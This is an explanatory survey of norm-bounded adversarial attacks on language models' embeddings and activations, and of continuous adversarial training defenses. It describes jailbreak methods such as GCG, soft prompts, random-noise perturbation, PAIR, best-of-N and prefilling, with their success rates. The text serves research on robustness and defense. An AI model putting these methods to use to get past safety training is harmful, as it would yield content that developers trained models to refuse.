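# Norm-bounded attacks and defenses in the embedding and latent space of language models

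## What is a norm-bounded attack, and what is there to perturb in a language model?

In a norm-bounded attack, an attacker changes the numbers a neural network works on to make it give a wrong output. The attacker can choose any change whose size stays under a fixed limit. Researchers developed the idea for image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to a class such as "cat" or "stop sign", and it became their usual way of measuring how well a classifier holds up against an adversary. Since 2023, several groups have applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. There, the attacker usually wants an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse.

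### The image case

To a computer, a picture is a vector: a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. Call the list x and its correct label y. The attacker adds a second list δ of the same length, the perturbation, and the classifier receives x + δ. A norm is a rule for measuring how long a vector is, and the limit on the attacker is

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

where ε is the radius and p tells which norm is in use. All the perturbations that satisfy this condition make up the norm ball. The L₂ norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The L∞ norm is the largest single entry, ignoring its sign, so an L∞ limit lets the attacker change every pixel at once but none of them by more than ε.

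All of this assumes that the correct label stays the same everywhere in the ball. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that an image with 8 bits per pixel discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond to differences smaller than that. For larger radii, the argument is just that people can see that a perturbed picture of a cat still shows a cat.

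Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote attack and defense as a single problem:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, L for the loss (a number that is large when the classifier is wrong) and E for the average over examples. The inner maximum is the attack. The outer minimum is adversarial training, which adjusts the weights so that even the worst perturbation in the ball does little damage. If the inner maximum is small for some picture, no perturbation in the ball fools the network on that picture, whatever method the attacker uses. This guarantee does not cover perturbations outside the ball. Computing the maximum exactly is usually infeasible for a large network, so in practice the guarantee depends on how well the search finds bad perturbations.

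The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

1. Start δ at a random point in the ball.
2. Run the network on x + δ and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each pixel, this gives how fast the loss rises as the pixel gets brighter.
3. Move δ a short way in the direction that raises the loss. With an L∞ ball, this means adding a step size α to the entries where the gradient is positive and subtracting α where it is negative.
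4. Pull δ back into the ball if it has left. For L∞, cut off every entry at +ε or −ε. For L₂, shrink the whole vector until its length is ε.
5. Go back to step 2, for a few steps or a few dozen.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and α is 0.004. An entry that starts at zero and takes three steps of α in the same direction reaches 0.012, and the projection returns it to 0.01. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM; Goodfellow et al.) takes a single step of size ε.

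PGD can miss the worst point in the ball because the loss has many separate peaks there. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different peaks, but the peaks were nearly the same height. They concluded that an attacker who relies on gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that an isolated higher peak could exist.

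### Why small changes add up

The simplest classifier computes a linear score w·x, multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results, and decides by the sign of the score. One can work out the worst perturbation for it by hand. The new score is w·x + w·δ, so the attacker wants w·δ to be as large as possible (or as negative as possible). Under an L∞ limit, each entry of δ does the most when it equals +ε or −ε, with the sign that matches its weight. The total change is then

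ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

The sum in brackets is the L₁ norm of w. L₁ is the dual norm of L∞, meaning that it gives the largest value w·δ can take when δ has L∞ size 1. Every norm has a dual (L₂ is its own), and the worst change to a linear score is always the radius times the dual norm of the weights.

With 4,096 weights, each of size 0.02, the L₁ norm of the weights is 81.92. At an L∞ radius of 0.01, the worst perturbation therefore shifts the score by 0.01 × 81.92 ≈ 0.82. This is enough to move an input's score from +0.40 to −0.42 and flip the decision, although no entry changes by more than 0.01.

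Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each entry moves by +0.01 or −0.01 at random, the contributions mostly cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.013, which is 64 times less. The effect of a perturbation aligned with the weights grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, while the effect of noise grows only with its square root. The gap is therefore a factor of 64 at 4,096 dimensions, and it widens as the number of dimensions increases. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same gap in a real network that classifies handwritten digits. The network misclassified at least 86% of their adversarial images after training with random noise, compared with 17.9% after training on adversarial images.

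The example also shows that a radius means little unless the norm is specified. An L₂ ball of radius 0.01 allows a shift of only 0.013 in the same score. The perturbation that caused the shift of 0.82 has an L₂ length of 0.64.

For a deep network, the gradient of the loss takes the place of w. In *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, Park and Lee (2021) derived that, to a first approximation, the most a perturbation of an image classifier's hidden layer can change the loss is the radius times the dual norm of the gradient at that layer. The accuracy of this approximation is open to dispute. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a lot of non-linear behavior even close to the original image, and more of it in the FGSM direction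 than in random ones. The calculation above is therefore exact for a linear score but only a rough guide for anything deeper, which is a good reason for PGD to recompute the gradient at every step.

### From a prompt to an answer

A language model has to convert text into numbers, whereas an image is already a vector of brightnesses. A program called a tokenizer first cuts a sentence such as "How do I pick a lock?" into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) from a fixed vocabulary. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the next steps in a decoder-only transformer, the design behind most chatbots. For each token, the model looks up one row of a large table. That row is the token embedding, a vector of real numbers.

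The embedding then becomes the starting value of the residual stream, which passes through the model's layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from the current and earlier positions in the prompt, and a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. Both blocks read the stream and add their result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any depth as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by another table to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a complete answer is the product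 of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

The vectors are long. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, and at each layer the residual stream vector for one token has 4,096 entries, as many as the worked example. A 20-token prompt has 81,920 entries per layer.

An attacker who can run the model on their own computer can add a real-valued perturbation to the token embeddings, before the first layer, or to the residual stream after some later layer, where the values are called latent activations. Both are continuous attacks. For the embeddings, *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) gives each token its own ball, so ‖δᵢ‖ₚ ≤ ε must hold separately for every position i. A perturbation of the embeddings passes through every layer,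 while one added after layer 20 acts directly on what the first 20 layers have computed, so those layers cannot correct it. In either case, the layers add to the stream without overwriting it, so the perturbation stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

The size of δ matters only relative to the vector it is added to, because each block rescales the stream to a standard length before processing it. Goodfellow and colleagues encountered a similar problem in 2014 when they perturbed the hidden layers of image networks whose activations had no upper limit. The networks adapted during training by making their activations so large that a perturbation of fixed size was negligible. In language models, researchers often state the radius as a fraction of the average length of a token embedding.

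The assumption about the correct label also means something different for language models. Because nobody can look at a perturbed embedding and say what it depicts, researchers assume that a harmful request remains harmful anywhere in the ball, so refusing it remains the right response. This seems safe for a tiny ball but is harder to defend for a large one, because a big enough change could turn one word's embedding into another's.

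### Why gradients do not give better tokens

A chatbot user can't type an embedding, so an attack through the text box has to be discrete, meaning that it consists of actual tokens. The gradient is much less useful for finding such an attack.

PGD works on images because a pixel value can change slightly and still be valid, whereas tokens are discrete. The gradient shows which way to move a token's embedding, but the resulting vector is almost never a row of the embedding table. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) optimizes embeddings this way, with no limit on the size of the change, and notes that the results do not correspond to words. They also do not carry over directly to other models, since each model has its own embedding space. Rounding to the nearest real token after a small step usually returns the token the attacker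 started from. A jump to a different token can be so long that the gradient, which describes only the immediate neighborhood, no longer predicts the effect on the loss. Trying every combination is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁰ possible sequences of 20 tokens.

In June 2023 it looked as if this might protect language models. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried two existing text attacks on Vicuna, a chatbot with some safety training, and got it to produce toxic text at most 8% of the time. Models that accept images as well as text were easy to attack with perturbed images. But Carlini and colleagues also built test cases in which brute force had already found a successful text, and the text attacks still missed it. They took the low success rates as a sign that the attacks were weak and conjectured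 that better ones would come.

The next month, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and improves the string until the model is likely to begin its answer with something like "Sure, here is". GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist tokens for each position in the string, by roughly estimating how much each token in the vocabulary would lower the attacker's loss. It then draws a random batch of single-token swaps from these shortlists, runs the model on each to get the exact loss, makes the best swap and repeats the process. On Vicuna, GCG elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviors. In a stricter test, where the model had to produce an exact target string, GCG succeeded 88 times in 100, while two earlier gradient-based methods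 never succeeded. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, a single GCG attack takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations. This is the main reason why continuous attacks, which need only a few gradient steps, look attractive for adversarial training.

### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

A prompt that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse is a jailbreak. Many people write them by hand, for instance by asking the model to play a villain in a story. Besides GCG, four automatic or semi-automatic attacks come up again and again as tests of a defense:

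- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request over and over in light of the target model's replies.
- AutoDAN breeds jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the variants that work best and produces new ones from them.
- Best-of-N sampling makes random changes to the characters of a request and collects a great many answers, up to 10,000 per request in some tests, until one of them is harmful.
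- Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's own answer and letting the model continue from there.

Prefilling requires an interface that lets the user write in the model's turn, which ordinary chat windows do not allow. Once an answer begins harmfully, the model tends to continue that way. Prefilling exploits this tendency, and Carlini and colleagues also relied on it.

The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR). *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a widely used collection of harmful requests, defines it as the share of test prompts that elicit the harmful behavior, as decided by a classifier. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes the average over repeated attempts from rates that count a request as broken if any of N attempts succeeds, or if any of several attacks does (the best-of-all ASR). If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success,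 the average is 1%, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%.

Measuring ASR also requires a way to decide which answers are harmful. Early work searched for stock refusal phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) lists phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and counts any answer without them as a success for the attacker. Mazeika and colleagues found that ASR measured this way could change by up to 30% depending on how many tokens the model was allowed to generate. Most researchers now use a trained classifier or a second language model as the judge, which is better, but results still depend on the judge. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave the same GCG outputs from two Llama models to eight judges and got success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge rated the older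 Llama model as clearly safer and another leaned the opposite way, while the human labels, all from one annotator, showed little difference. Under every judge, however, a far stronger attack that disables refusal inside the model beat GCG by at least 58 points. Large differences in ASR therefore probably remain when the judge changes, but differences of a few points between papers may not.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports worse results, with judges barely better than chance at matching human labels. But the human labelers saw only outputs that one automatic judge had already marked as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge would get right. Its finding about best-of-N sampling is more worrying for the tests discussed here. An attack that collects thousands of answers will eventually find one that the judge wrongly marks as harmful, and in one comparison best-of-N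 fell from the most successful attack to the least successful after a correction for such errors.

### Earlier embedding perturbations, and two open questions

Researchers were perturbing embeddings before jailbreaks became a concern. Around 2020, SMART and FreeLB added small adversarial perturbations to the token embeddings of BERT, an earlier kind of language model used mostly to classify text. The aim was to regularize the model, that is, to keep it from fitting its training data too closely, by making its output change smoothly as the embeddings change. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, the main goal of this work was better results on ordinary language tasks. Adversarial training had already had this side benefit in image research, where it cut the error on clean handwritten digits from 0.94% to 0.84% in Goodfellow and colleagues' first experiments. Resistance to attackers seeking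 harmful answers became the goal only later, with chatbots meant to refuse such requests.

In 2023, Zou and colleagues asked whether language models would repeat the history of computer vision. They observed that hardly anyone uses the best defenses for image classifiers, because they take a lot of computation, lower accuracy on ordinary images and usually stop only a narrowly defined attack. This raises two questions for language models. The first is whether progress will stall as it did for images, where accuracy under attack rose for some years and then levelled off well below accuracy on clean images. The second is which prompts that people can type, and which kinds of harm, lie outside the ball, so that a model can remain vulnerable to them even after it has learned to withstand every small perturbation of its embeddings or activations.

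## Where is the ball placed in a language model, and what can an attacker do inside it?

In an image classifier, the natural place for the ball is around the pixels, but a language model has several possible places. An attacker who runs the model can change the token embeddings or the activations at any layer, and can also insert extra vectors that correspond to no token. Researchers have tried all of these, sometimes with a radius but often without one, so an attack success rate means little without knowing which perturbations were allowed.

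### One ball around each token

With the per-token balls that Xhonneux and colleagues use, the attacker can move each embedding in the prompt by an L₂ distance of at most ε but cannot change the prompt's length or order. A suffix attack such as GCG leaves the request unchanged and adds tokens after it, which can be any text. Neither set of possible inputs contains the other, because the ball includes vectors that match no token, and the suffix makes the prompt longer.

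A 20-token prompt with 4,096 entries per embedding gives the attacker 81,920 numbers to set. Xhonneux and colleagues used radii from 0.05 to 0.1 of the average embedding length, depending on the model. Take 0.05, and use the average embedding length as the unit. If every token's perturbation uses its full radius, the total L₂ change is

√(20 × 0.05²) = 0.05 × √20 ≈ 0.22

The whole prompt has a length of about √20 ≈ 4.5 in the same unit, so the change is still 5% of it. If the change to one embedding is spread evenly over its entries, each entry changes by about 0.0008, compared with a typical entry size of about 0.016.

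An attacker can do more when the limit ε applies to each token than when it applies to the prompt as a whole. To a first approximation, a perturbation within per-token L₂ balls can increase the attacker's objective by at most ε times the sum of the gradient lengths at each token. If the prompt has 20 tokens and the gradient has length g at each, the maximum is 20εg. A single L₂ ball of radius ε around the whole prompt would allow only √20 × εg, or about 4.5εg. The per-token limit therefore allows an increase about 4.5 times as large, and about 45 times as large for a 2,000-token prompt.

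### Why the radius is a fraction

Embeddings are longer in some models than in others, for reasons that need not have anything to do with robustness. Suppose an engineer multiplies the embedding table by ten, along with everything the layers add to the residual stream. Since each block rescales the stream anyway, the model gives the same answers as before, provided it also rescales before the final table, as the Llama models do. But a perturbation of fixed length is now ten times smaller relative to the vectors it joins. The model would look more robust at that radius although nothing about its behavior had changed. Stating the radius as a fraction of the average embedding length removes the problem, at least on average. (A token with an embedding half as long as the average can still change by 10% when the radius is 0.05.)

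Hidden layers are harder to deal with. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) put a separate L₂ ball at each of several layers of the residual stream. Their jailbreak experiments used layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, and perturbed only the prompt positions. For the 20-token prompt, four layers give the attacker 327,680 numbers to choose. The perturbations also build on one another, since the change made at layer 8 passes through eight more layers before the attacker adds the next one. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the radius by trying a range of values.

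If one group uses a radius of 2 in the hidden layers of its model and another uses 6, a reader can't tell which attacker is stronger without knowing how long the activations are at those layers. *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* (Chen, Dong and Xie, 2026) measured the L₂ length of the activations for 100 prompts and found that it grows by orders of magnitude from the early layers to the late ones. For example, if an activation vector has length 10 in an early layer and 300 in a late one, a perturbation of length 6 is 60% of the first but only 2% of the second. The width and general scale of the activations also differ between models, so a radius of 6 in one model can easily be a smaller perturbation, relative to the activations, than a radius of 2 in another.

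Dividing by the length would still leave the question of shape. Activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, so Sheshadri and colleagues call a round ball "arguably unnatural" in latent space. An attacker can use the whole radius in a direction in which real text hardly ever moves the activations, while the same distance may be ordinary in another direction. When training a model to forget what it knew about Harry Potter, they tried rescaling the space so that the activations varied equally in every direction, applying the limit there and converting the perturbation back, which turns the ball into an ellipsoid. The model forgot less, but it also lost less of its general ability. They had also changed the training to update only a small add-on to the weights, so it is hard to know how much of this came from the shape.

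### Attacks with no radius, or with a different limit

Many attacks set no radius, as in Schwinn and colleagues (2023). In *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024), Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues appended 1, 5 or 20 freely optimized vectors, called a soft prompt, to the request. They left the request's own embeddings unchanged because attacks that altered them tended to overfit, which could make the model's text worse. With 20 vectors, the attacker controls 81,920 numbers, as many as in the example above, but nothing keeps the vectors close to any token.

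*Continuous Embedding Attacks via Clipped Inputs in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* (2024) limits each entry of an embedding separately. An entry may differ from its average over the whole vocabulary by at most some multiple of its standard deviation. The allowed embeddings form a box centered on the vocabulary's average embedding rather than on the prompt. The attack doesn't need a request, because the attacker specifies only the opening of the answer.

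The box is also very large. The tightest version the researchers tested extends five standard deviations in each direction. An embedding with 4,096 entries, each about one standard deviation from the average, lies about 64 standard deviations from the center, and a corner of the box lies five times as far away. Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, found that the average embedding of Llama 2 is close to zero, so an embedding's distance from the center is roughly its length. By that estimate, the distance from the center to a corner is about 100 times the radius of a ball that extends 0.05 from its token.

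Random noise falls in between. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026) adds an independent draw from a normal distribution to every entry of the prompt's embeddings. These draws have no strict limit, but the length of a vector of 4,096 of them is almost always within a few percent of 64 standard deviations, so the vector is in effect a random point close to the surface of a ball.

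### What these attacks achieve

The 2023 attack on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 triggered the response the attacker wanted for every request in the test set, taking an average of only 8.8 passes through the model. But Schwinn and colleagues found that the responses were not always useful, because the model sometimes drifted into repeating the same phrase.

*Soft Prompt Threats* covers four 7-billion-parameter models. With a separate soft prompt for each request, the attack worked on at least 97.9% of requests for Vicuna, Mistral and LlamaGuard, counting success at any checkpoint during the optimization. For Llama 2, the detailed results give a rate of 89.4% with one vector, 96.7% with five and 100% with twenty, although the main text gives 100% throughout. When Schwinn and colleagues counted only the first answer that began as intended, the rate for Llama 2 fell to between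 54% and 69%, while the rates for the other models stayed above 93%.

Llama 2 is the most informative of the four models. LlamaGuard is a model for moderating conversations, and the Mistral version is a base model without chat training. The scoring was lenient, since any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. A separate toxicity classifier gave significantly higher scores under attack for every model except Vicuna.

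A single soft prompt can also work for many requests. Schwinn and colleagues optimized one on a quarter of the test set, applied it to the other three quarters, and reached 93.6% on Llama 2. Fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals reached 88.8% and needed more memory.

They used the same attack to look for knowledge that a model was supposed to have lost. The original Llama 2 answered 19 of 55 questions about Harry Potter, and a version trained to forget the books answered 2. Under the best attack, the second model gave the right answer at least once for 17 questions. However, the attack was only slightly better than repeated sampling. Asking each question 100 times with more random sampling and no perturbation recovered 28% of the answers, compared with 31% for the attack.

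In the clipped-input results, a larger set of perturbations did not always help the attacker. On a Llama model with 7 billion parameters and an input of 40 vectors, the success rate late in the optimization was 62% without the box and 83% with it. With 100 vectors, the box raised the rate from 30% to 60%. But with a single vector, the tightest box cut the rate from 88% to 8%, and only the loosest one raised it, to 95%.

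This probably happens because the optimizer and the scorer use different criteria. The optimizer makes a particular opening more likely, while the scorer in *Continuous Embedding Attacks via Clipped Inputs in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* also checks the rest of the answer and rejects refusals and heavy repetition. With a lot of freedom and time, the optimizer finds vectors that force the opening but ruin everything after it. With an input of 100 randomly initialized vectors, the success rate fell from 72% early in the run to 18% at the end. A low success rate for a continuous attack may therefore mean that the attack broke the model's ability to write, rather than that the model resisted it.

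The most recent measurements are consistent with this. In October 2026, Dubey and colleagues compared several attacks on six open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They used 100 harmful requests, collected 20 answers to each, and counted a request as broken if any answer was harmful. A language model judged the answers, and the researchers read all those it marked as harmful.

| Model | No attack | Improved GCG | Soft prompt | Random noise |
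|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 44% | 58% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13% | 78% | 95% | 100% |
| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 65% | 75% | 100% |
| GLM-4-9B | 56% | 77% | 88% | 100% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 95% | 70% | 100% |

The last two models comply with almost every request even without an attack, so we can learn little about attacks from their results. But the soft prompt lowered Mistral's rate from 99% to 70%, which makes sense only if the attack damaged the answers. On Llama 3.1, the soft prompt scored higher than the improved GCG, but its 58% is far below the near-perfect scores of 2024. The newer test used different requests and stricter scoring, so models have not necessarily become more robust.

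The results in the noise column are surprising because random noise did so little in the linear example. Repetition explains part of the difference, since Dubey and colleagues tried 20 draws of noise on every request and more on requests that those didn't break. But 20 answers without noise broke only 8% of requests on Llama 3.1, so the noise must have interfered with refusal more than with the ability to answer. Dubey and colleagues chose a noise level for each model and give it in absolute terms, so one cannot compare it with a radius of 0.05 without knowing each model's embedding lengths.

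### How much text one vector controls

Jailbreaks are a loose test of control, because many different answers count as harmful. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, used a much stricter one. The attacker changes the activations of the first few tokens, just after the embedding layer, and the model must then produce an exact sequence of tokens that Fort drew at random. The longer the sequence, the less often this works. Fort defined t_max as the length at which half of the attempts succeed, and found that

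t_max = κ × f × a / n

Here a is the number of tokens whose activations the attacker controls, and f is the share of entries in each activation vector that the attacker may change. The attacker may need the same perturbation to work on n prompts at once, each with its own target. The constant κ is the number of output tokens that the attacker can dictate by fully controlling one vector, and it differs from model to model.

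In the Pythia family, κ was about 24 for the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, and about 128 for one with 1.4 billion. An attacker who controls half the entries of one vector in the larger model can dictate about 64 tokens, or about 32 if the same perturbation has to work for two prompts. Fort tried twelve combinations of a, f and n on the larger model, and all fell close to the same line.

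Fort explains the law by counting bits. A vector with d entries of 16 bits each holds 16d bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 takes 15.6 bits. If the attacker needs χ bits of input to fix one bit of output, then

κ = 16d / (15.6 × χ) ≈ d / χ

For the Pythia models, χ was between 15 and 25, so an attacker needs roughly that many entries for each token of output. The formula also predicts that κ grows in proportion to the width d, but the evidence for this is weaker. Three of the models have a width of 2,048, and their values of κ are 128, 78 and 43, so although width matters, something about the training or the architecture can change κ threefold. The widest model, a Pythia with 2,560 entries, has a κ of 105, which is lower than that of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia.

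The same counting lets us compare activations with tokens. On the smallest Pythia, Fort replaced tokens one at a time, trying the whole vocabulary at each position, and needed about 8 replacements to force one token of output. A single activation vector forced 24 output tokens. But a token carries 15.6 bits and a vector in this model carries 8,192, so the token attack was about 2.6 times more efficient per bit of input. On this view, limiting an attacker to text protects a model mostly by removing nearly all of the attacker's options. The figure of 8 may be an overestimate, because a search that never revisits an earlier choice can miss better combinations.

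An attacker can also control tokens far from the perturbed vector. Putting up to 100 unrelated tokens between the vector and the target made no visible difference, and after 2,000 tokens an attacker could still control about 8 target tokens with one vector.

Fort's law is based on how many entries the attacker controls, with no limit on how far each one moves. In a norm ball, by contrast, the attacker may change every entry, but only slightly. Fort leaves perturbations of limited size to later work, and Schwinn and colleagues did not examine whether more robust models require larger perturbations. The success rates above therefore come from attacks with no radius, or with limits far looser than the balls used in training. They don't measure how often attacks succeed against an ordinary chat model when each embedding can move by only 5%.

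### Who can mount these attacks

Anyone who has the model's weights can change its embeddings directly, but a person typing into a chat window cannot. Gradient-based attacks need the weights to compute the gradient, while adding random noise only requires the ability to change the numbers that enter the first layer.

Fort describes two designs in which outside material enters a model as vectors without first becoming tokens. Some retrieval systems encode documents and insert the resulting vectors next to the prompt's activations, and many models that accept images do the same with pictures. Whoever supplies the document or picture then has some influence over the activations, although the encoder limits which vectors they can produce. This is consistent with the 2023 finding that models were easy to attack through images at a time when text attacks mostly failed.

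An attacker can also optimize vectors on an open model and then convert them into text. Chacko and colleagues pull the vectors toward the average embedding during optimization, then round each one to the nearest token. On Llama 2, the resulting text succeeded on 38% of requests under the more lenient of their two thresholds, compared with 13.5% for GCG. This is a discrete attack, however, and is much weaker than the continuous attacks on the same model.

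An attacker who holds the weights can also fine-tune them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, including some with special defenses. Most of the attacks fine-tuned the weights, and one perturbed the embeddings. The paper scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 and counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by at most 10%. For every model, the worst attack scored above 0.74. That attack was typically a form of fine-tuning, so the figure does not measure the effect of embedding attacks alone. But it shows that a model could withstand every perturbation of its embeddings and still be unsafe if someone fine-tunes it.

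### Why the perturbations do not carry over to other models

Jailbreak text that works on one model often works on another, so attackers can use open models to prepare attacks on closed ones. Perturbations of embeddings and activations generally do not transfer between models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference using two networks that give the same output for every input but represent the input differently inside.

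The first network turns an input x into a representation φ(x) and computes its output as w·φ(x). The second uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is an invertible matrix, and the weights Qᵀw. Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, so the outputs are identical, and a change to x has the same effect on both networks. But if the attacker adds δ to the representation, the output changes by w·δ in the first network and by w·(Qδ) in the second, and these amounts generally differ.

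Suppose Q is a random rotation. The best attack on the first network within an L₂ ball points in the direction of w, and the share of its effect that carries over to the second network is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. This share averages zero and is typically about 1/√H in size, where H is the number of entries in the representation. With 4,096 entries, that is 1/64, or about 1.6%, and half the time the effect goes in the wrong direction. The chance that even 10% carries over, in either direction, is less than three in a billion. The perturbation therefore affects the second network no more than random noise of the same length, which was also 64 times weaker than an aligned perturbation in the linear example.

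Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, so they also tested the idea in practice. They trained ten image classifiers with the same architecture and data, varying only the random seed. Pixel perturbations made for one classifier worked almost as well on the others, but perturbations of the hidden layers rarely did, except occasionally at the first layer.

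For language models, most soft prompts of 80 vectors optimized on one model had no effect when applied to others. The tests used only models of the same width, because the vectors would not fit otherwise. The evidence is somewhat weaker here because the attack was unreliable even on the model it was made for, with results varying widely between random seeds.

This is consistent with the success of random noise in Dubey and colleagues' tests. A soft prompt made for another model leaves the request's own embeddings intact, whereas Dubey and colleagues disturbed those embeddings directly, at a level chosen for each model, and retried until something worked. A perturbation that fails to transfer loses the advantage of having been optimized, but the model can still be vulnerable to other perturbations.

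Models with a common origin are an exception. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on three different datasets and saved it at several stages, which gave them 13 related models including the original. Soft prompts transferred well among these, often with no loss of success. The activations of any two of the 13 pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. For models that different developers trained independently, the similarity was less than 0.05.

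A second measure of similarity, which ignores rotations, also reached 0.99 for some of the independent pairs. Two models can thus organize information in much the same way even though perturbations optimized for one don't work on the other, as the argument about Q predicts. But many of the open models that people download are fine-tuned versions of a few originals, and an attacker may be able to reuse a soft prompt across models from the same original.

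## How is a model trained to resist perturbed embeddings, and how well does it work?

The best-known way to apply the min-max scheme from image classifiers to a language model is continuous adversarial training (CAT), which Xhonneux and colleagues published in 2024. They perturbed the embeddings of harmful requests during training, then tested whether the model had also become harder to jailbreak with real text.

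### One training step

CAT needs two kinds of data. The first is a set of triples from HarmBench: a harmful request x, a harmful answer ŷ and a safe answer y, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The second is a set of ordinary conversations, seven for every triple. A training step on one triple starts with ten steps of PGD on the embeddings of the harmful request, with each token's perturbation kept inside its own L₂ ball. Before each projection, the attack makes the update

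δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ log f(ŷ | x + δ))

where f(ŷ | x + δ) is the probability that the model gives the harmful answer to the perturbed request. After the tenth step, the optimizer holds δ fixed, computes the loss on the perturbed request and updates the weights to reduce it.

In adversarial training for image classifiers, the attacker usually just tries to make the correct label less likely. For language models, the attack has a target output, because a jailbreaker wants a specific kind of answer and not just any failure to refuse.

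The loss has three parts:

L = −0.5 · log f(y | x + δ) + 0.5 · log f(ŷ | x + δ) − log f(yᵤ | xᵤ)

The first term is the toward loss, which falls as the refusal becomes more likely. The second is the away loss, which falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely. The third is the utility loss, the usual training loss on an unperturbed conversation with prompt xᵤ and reply yᵤ. Without it, a model could reach a low loss by refusing everything.

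Xhonneux and colleagues kept most of the model's weights fixed and trained only LoRA adapters, small matrices that add a correction to each linear layer. They stored the model itself at 4-bit precision to save memory.

The away loss has no lower bound, because the log of a probability goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. In preliminary experiments it tended to dominate training, and models that pushed it too far stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set a cut-off c for the away loss and another for the toward loss. Above the cut-off, the loss L′ counts in full. Below it, the loss becomes

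0.999c + 0.001L′

so any further reduction earns only a thousandth of the usual reward. (The paper's main text prints the two cases the other way round, which would leave almost no gradient at the start of training, but its appendix describes the version given here.) The away cut-off was −5 for most models, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.7%. The toward cut-off was 0.5, or about 61%.

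### CAPO, a version without chat data

Xhonneux and colleagues also proposed continuous adversarial preference optimization, or CAPO. It adapts a common way of training on pairs of better and worse answers. The attack is the same as in CAT, but the loss compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, f₀:

h = log [f(y | x + δ) / f₀(y | x)] − log [f(ŷ | x + δ) / f₀(ŷ | x)]

L = (h − 1/(2β))²

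The quantity h measures how much more the model under attack favors refusal over the harmful answer than the original model does without an attack. With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2, so the odds of refusal against the harmful answer should be e² ≈ 7.4 times those of the original model.

Suppose the attack, early in training, makes the harmful answer 20 times as likely and leaves the refusal's probability unchanged. Then h is −log 20 ≈ −3, and the loss is (−3 − 2)² = 25. The loss reaches zero at h = 2 and rises beyond that, so minimizing it doesn't push the harmful answer's probability ever lower. Xhonneux and colleagues argue that this also keeps the model close to the original, which is why CAPO doesn't need the conversations.

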